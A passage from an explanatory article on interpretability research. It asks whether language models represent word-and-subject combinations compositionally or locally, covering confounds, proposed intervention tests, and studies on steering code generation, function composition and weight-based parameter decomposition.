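A network can have a strong XOR signal without a separate direction for every pair. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a decoder for an XOR also worked on a different set of stimuli, with accuracy near its ceiling throughout learning, so the neurons used much the same XOR direction for both sets. Such a direction acts as another shared feature, like the one for "a space comes next".

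### Controlling for the rest of the text

Ordinary text makes all of these tests harder to interpret, because tokens and subjects don't vary independently of everything else. Suppose a model adds three directions, one each for the current token, the subject and the previous token. If "the" follows "of" more often in physics than in fiction, the average activation for "the" will contain more of the "of" direction in physics. If "a" follows "of" equally often in both subjects, the averages for the two words will have an interaction residual, even though the model only adds directions. Zhang and Marin-Llobet avoided much of this problem by choosing sentences from the same small bank for every timer combination.

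Unequal frequencies can create a false interaction in another way. Suppose that 90% of red things are triangles and 10% of blue things are, with squares making up the rest. If we average all red items and all blue items, the difference is

(u₍red₎ − u₍blue₎) + 0.8(w₍triangle₎ − w₍square₎)

Most of the difference between the shapes has ended up in the estimate for colour, so subtracting that estimate would leave a residual even in a perfectly compositional code. Averaging each combination separately and then weighting all combinations equally fixes this. Rare combinations still have noisier averages, so the test also needs an estimate of how much interaction the noise alone would produce. A probe trained to detect "red" mainly on triangles has a similar weakness, since it may also respond to triangles and then fail on red squares.

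The choice of layer also matters. A high interaction share is less surprising in an MLP than in the residual stream, where Zhang and Marin-Llobet made their measurements, because MLPs are well suited to detecting conjunctions of features. For example, on a grid of two colours and two shapes, a ReLU neuron that outputs 1 for red triangles and 0 for the other three combinations has an interaction share of one-third, the same as a local code.

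None of these studies tested "the" in different subjects, or the MLP in which Bricken and colleagues found their pair latents. An experiment could do both by taking about ten function words in each of ten subjects, keeping the neighbouring words the same where possible, and averaging the MLP activations within each of the hundred combinations. A compositional code would give an interaction share close to the noise level, and a perpendicular local code would give about 82%. A probe for physics, trained on nine of the words and tested on the tenth, would show whether the model represents the subject similarly across words.

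## Can interventions show which code the model uses?

Geometric tests measure what a layer's activations contain, but later layers may not use all of it. If the next layer multiplies the activation vector by a weight matrix, any component that the matrix maps to zero has no effect on the result. To find out whether a component matters, researchers can change it, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the model's predictions before and after.

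Interventions suit this question because changing one part has different effects in the two codes. In a compositional code, switching from "a" to "the" adds the same vector in every subject. Two tests of this follow from the definitions, using "the" and "a" in physics and cooking text. These tests are proposals, and the closest published experiments use programming tasks and factual questions.

### Transferring a difference

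The transfer test needs sentences in which either article would fit, with the same neighbouring words where possible. Averaging the activations at one layer gives four vectors, one for each article in each subject. The experimenter then adds the difference between the articles, estimated in cooking text, to the activation for "a" in physics:

x′ = h(a, physics) + h(the, cooking) − h(a, cooking)

The remaining layers turn x′ into a prediction of the next word, which the experimenter compares with the prediction for "the" in physics.

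In a compositional code, the two cooking terms cancel, as do the two terms for "a". What remains is u₍the₎ + w₍physics₎, which is exactly the activation for "the" in physics, so the predictions should match. In a local code with perpendicular directions,

x′ = p₍a, physics₎ + p₍the, cooking₎ − p₍a, cooking₎

None of these vectors points in the direction for "the" in physics. A later neuron that detects that combination would stay off, while neurons for "a" in physics and "the" in cooking might both fire.

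In a mixed code, the general effects transfer, but the interaction residual (whatever "the" in physics has beyond the separate effects of "the" and physics) does not. In the earlier example with four possible next words, "electron" would still be the most likely word after the transfer, but its probability would be 78% instead of 96%, provided the residuals for the other three combinations don't affect those words.

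A simple score is the share of the gap that the edit closes:

1 − D(target, edited)/D(target, unedited)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the target is the prediction for "the" in physics. A score of 1 means a perfect transfer, and 0 means that the edit brought the prediction no closer to the target. Because averages are noisy, the score is best compared with that of the same edit estimated in physics text. A random vector of the same length serves as a control.

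### Removing the interaction

The removal test subtracts the interaction residual r(the, physics) from the activation for "the" in physics and measures which predictions get worse. In a compositional code, the residual is only noise, so removing it should change little. In a mixed code, removing it should worsen only some predictions. For example, "electron" might again drop to 78%, but nouns would stay more likely than verbs.

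In a local code, the subtraction should cause broad damage. If there are ten words and ten subjects, and the pair directions are perpendicular and equal in length, the result contains only 19% of the pair's own direction, plus 9% of each of the 18 directions for pairs that share its word or subject. A later neuron tuned to "the" in physics would then receive less than a fifth of its normal input.

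| Test | Compositional | Mixed | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from cooking to physics | prediction matches "the" in physics | right kind of word, less confidence | prediction does not match |
| Removal of the residual | almost no change | predictions specific to the pair worsen | most predictions worsen |

### When these tests can mislead

The table assumes that the layers after the edit are nonlinear, but in Bricken and colleagues' transformer the path from the MLP to the output is nearly linear. The logits for x′ would therefore be the logits for "a" in physics, plus those for "the" in cooking, minus those for "a" in cooking. If the correct logits are additive, as they may roughly be for function words, this sum equals the logits for "the" in physics. A local code would then pass the transfer test, and removing the residual would do no harm. In that transformer, the tests could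 show whether the interaction affects predictions but not which code the MLP uses, so a deeper model would allow a better test.

The experimenter also has to make the edit at a layer where the model has already mixed the word with its context. A transformer's first activation for a word is its embedding, which doesn't yet depend on the subject, so the transfer succeeds trivially there. Attention also gives later layers access to earlier words. If the experimenter changed the subject instead of the article, the model might recover the original subject from the rest of the text, whereas it has no other source for the current word.

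An edited activation may also be unlike any the model normally produces. If removing the residual makes predictions worse, the model may need the residual, or the later layers may work poorly on unusual vectors. Subtracting a different pair's residual gives a rough estimate of how much damage any such edit causes. A successful transfer is easier to interpret than a failed one, because an unusual vector is unlikely to produce the right prediction by accident.

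### Transferring programming languages and functions

In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) ran a transfer test on programming tasks. Their prompts could specify a function (such as adding up the digits of a number), a programming language, and a strategy (iteration or recursion). If a model represents each of these separately and adds the representations, the change in representation from "sum of digits" to "product of digits" should be the same in Rust as in Java.

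They first looked for a place to make the edit. Every prompt ended with the same formatting instruction. Once the model had read the prompt, they stopped it from attending to the task description, so it could use only what it had stored at the final instruction. They screened 26 models on 31 tasks in ten languages, and the models that were best at programming could often still write correct code. They chose the three models that did best, Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 4. They added RWKV-7, a recurrent model that carries its memory forward in a single state, and Pythia-6.9B, a control with little training on code.

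To change the function in a Rust prompt, for example, they averaged the difference in activations between the two functions over the other languages and added it to the stored activations. In a harder test, the prompt named neither a function nor a language, so they added one edit for the function and another for the language, each estimated separately. An edit succeeded if the resulting program was in the right language and passed six unit tests. All four functions worked on the digits of a number. Python was never the target, because the models write it by default.

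Edits estimated in other languages generally had most of the effect of edits estimated in the target language. Combining a function edit with a language edit also worked well. Supplying the function, language and strategy together was much harder, and the edits had no comparable effect in Pythia.

These successes would be hard to explain if the code were purely local. The averaged edit would contain a little of "digit product in Java", a little of "digit product in Haskell", and so on. It would leave "digit sum in Rust" in place, so the model should keep writing digit sums. One weakness is that the prompts used to estimate an edit had the same wording as the prompts that received it. When the wordings differed, the edits still mostly worked, but less often.

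The team ran two further experiments and reported counts for each model. In the first, they had the model read a single program, copied the stored activations into a prompt without the program, and asked the model to write the same function in another language. They used only cases in which the model could already write the function without looking back at the program. In the second, they estimated a change such as "double the result" from prompts with a different function, language and wording, then applied it to a new function.

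| Model | Function copied to another language | Change applied to a new function |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 263 of 282 | 48 of 160 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 248 of 260 | 71 of 160 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 173 of 177 | 88 of 160 |
| RWKV-7 13B | 307 of 307 | 111 of 160 |

The second experiment is closer to the transfer test for "the". Copying the stored activations preserves everything in them, including interactions, while an averaged difference keeps only what the examples have in common. The lower success rates in the last column are therefore what we would expect from a mixed code, though changes in wording may also have contributed. Many failures were partial. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program contained a recognizable but incorrect version of the requested change.

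Some results point to interactions more directly. When Christensen and colleagues took a strategy edit from Haskell and applied it to Java, Gemma sometimes wrote valid Java in a style that resembled Haskell. Strategy edits also worked better when the team estimated them in the target language. The team therefore added to their formula a term that depends on both strategy and language, which is equivalent to an interaction residual.

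The strength of an edit also mattered more than expected from a plain sum. In Gemma-4-31B, the team estimated a "square the result" edit from digit sums alone, then applied it to digit products and to the largest digit. The edit produced the right programs only over a limited range of strengths. They concluded that it behaves like a local operation rather than a fixed vector that works everywhere.

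Failed edits are harder to interpret than successful ones. Edits at the final instruction mostly failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, and the team saw a similar failure in a small transformer trained on artificial "languages" and "functions". A version of the small transformer that could attend to only eight positions at a time passed the combined test in 99% of trials. A version with full attention predicted the sequences almost equally well but passed in only 9%. Even with the correct prompt, the full-attention version passed in only about 8% of trials once it could no longer attend to the description. This suggests it had stored little where the team made the edit, so its failure doesn't show that it used a local code.

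### Step-by-step and direct answers

A task can also require a model to combine functions in sequence, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. The model could work out the author first or go straight from the book to the year. The direct route resembles a local code because it treats the combination as a single unit. However, the two routes differ in their steps of computation, and either could use activations that are sums of parts.

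In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) compared the two routes on 18 tasks, mainly in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's output layer to see which words score highest. For each example, they recorded the intermediate answer's reciprocal rank (1 for first place, ½ for second, and so on) at the layer where it ranked highest.

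When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite nearly always appeared as an intermediate answer. For "bogus", the steps would be "authentic" and then "auténtico". When the model went from a film to its director's year of birth, the director almost never appeared. Across all tasks, the intermediate answer had a reciprocal rank either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of examples, so in most examples it was either clearly present or barely present.

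The route depended strongly on the geometry of the embeddings. The model tended to solve a task directly when adding one fixed vector to each input's embedding gave a good approximation of the answer's direction in the output layer. This relationship explained 65% of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65). Accuracy was only weakly related to the route (r² = 0.22).

Depending on the task, the model failed to combine the two steps on 20% to 100% of the examples for which it could answer each step separately. On four representative tasks, this failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest.

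The logit lens only shows that an intermediate answer is readable, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also intervened. They took an activation from a run that translated the opposite of one word into German and inserted it into a run that translated the opposite of another word into Spanish. If the activation carries the first word's opposite, the Spanish word for that opposite should become more likely. It did, and the original answer became less likely. But the German word for the first word's opposite also became more likely, by about as much, so the activation also carried either the German answer or the instruction to translate into German.

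In two tasks about products and companies, the inserted activation had more effect on examples with a visible intermediate answer than on those without one. In an arithmetic task, it seemed mainly to transfer the final answer. Failing to find an intermediate answer with the logit lens is weak evidence for the direct route, because the model may store that answer in a form that the output layer can't read.

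### Can activations identify the model's features?

Both kinds of intervention start with parts the experimenter has chosen, such as "the" and physics. Finding the parts is a harder problem. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 essay from Apollo Research, argues that researchers can't solve it by studying one layer's activations in isolation, because they are likely to find features of the activations, which describe patterns in the data, instead of features of the model, which the model uses in its computations.

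In one example, a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent, but in the data the points (x, y) always lie on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activations, although no computation in the model uses it. In another example, ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. The other nine directions are side effects, but nothing in the activations distinguishes them from the one the next layer uses.

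In the essay's third example, the sparsity argument about coloured shapes, a sparse autoencoder merges colours and shapes that later layers read separately. Researchers could force the autoencoder to keep colours and shapes separate, but they would need to know in advance that the model uses them that way.

One of the authors added in the comments that the description in parts can also be the sparser one. With nine colours and nine shapes, and three of each active on average, a dictionary of 81 pairs has nine active latents, while a dictionary of 18 parts has six. The model might still use the 81 pairs because they make its later computations easier. The sparser description can therefore be wrong whether it uses pairs or parts.

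Heimersheim makes a related argument in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* If a model never saw Wikipedia in training but an autoencoder's training data include it, the autoencoder will probably find latents for Wikipedia's style, even though nothing in its training would have led the model to set aside a direction for that style. Heimersheim proposes testing whether someone given five real features and five invented ones can pick out the real ones without using the dataset. If the features belong to the model, its weights should act differently on the real features than on the invented ones.

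One commenter on the Apollo essay objected that steering (adding or removing a feature and watching the output) can show whether the model uses that feature. Another doubted that this is enough, because a direction close to a true feature would also have an effect. The transfer test partly avoids this problem because it checks a specific prediction about the edit's result in a subject that wasn't used to estimate the edit.

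Another commenter argued that it doesn't matter whether a model uses "red square" or "red" and "square". If red things are always squares or circles, the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together give the effect of "red", and both descriptions use concepts people can understand. This argument works for explaining the model on familiar inputs, but it works less well for predicting how the model handles a red triangle or for removing red from everything it processes, because those depend on whether the model has a shared direction for red.

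Others thought that activations were still a good place to start, because a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction. The researchers who had argued otherwise agreed that their argument was not conclusive. They suggested using information from several layers, or decomposing the model's weights.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into simple pieces. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum:

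W = o₁q₁ᵀ + o₂q₂ᵀ + …

The output of each piece is its output direction oᵢ, scaled by the inner product of the incoming activation and its reading direction qᵢ. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) states that the pieces should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any input.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter requirement. The method identifies which pieces the model needs for each input, and the output should then stay the same whether the other pieces are on, off or partly on. Earlier methods tested random combinations of those other pieces, whereas this one searches for the combinations that disrupt the output most.

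This requirement should discourage splitting. Suppose a model has one direction for "the", and a decomposition splits the piece that reads it into a copy for physics and a copy for cooking. The cooking copy is unnecessary in physics text, so leaving it on should not change the output. But it would, because it also reads "the", and the decomposition would fail the check. In a local code, the directions for "the" in cooking and "the" in physics are perpendicular, so a separate cooking piece would read zero in physics text and could stay on without changing the output. In principle, the method could therefore return parts, such as "the", from a compositional code and pairs, such as "the" in physics, from a local one.

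Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. They started with 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. They report that these pieces were about as interpretable as the latents of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The pieces also showed less feature splitting. As a further check, they edited some of the weights by hand, which changed the model's predictions about emotions as intended.

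We would expect less splitting if the model uses a compositional code and transcoders merge its parts, but also if the method is biased against pairs. To test for this bias, researchers could run the method on a network with a known local code and check whether it returns the pairs. In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of its authors said that the method would have difficulty separating circuits that are all active on every token, or that are always active together. "The" and physics often occur apart, so this limit should matter less for them.

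In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) object that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which decomposition the model uses. Their method decomposes the weights while learning features of the activations, and ties each piece of the weights to one feature. They compared it with Bushnaq and colleagues' method on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B.

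A language model judged the pieces found in Gemma-2-2B. It saw four examples that activated one piece and one that belonged to another, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20% with the older one, which is no better than guessing. The older method's pieces were also much more likely to be active on the same tokens. The older method had worked well on a four-layer model, so its poor result may mean that it doesn't scale easily to larger models.

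The new method also has a drawback for this question, because the BatchTopK encoder it uses to find activation features can mix them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in toy models that this can happen when L0, the average number of features active on each token, is too low. The new method uses an L0 of 32. If its encoder merged "the" with physics, the matching piece of the weights would also appear to belong to the pair.
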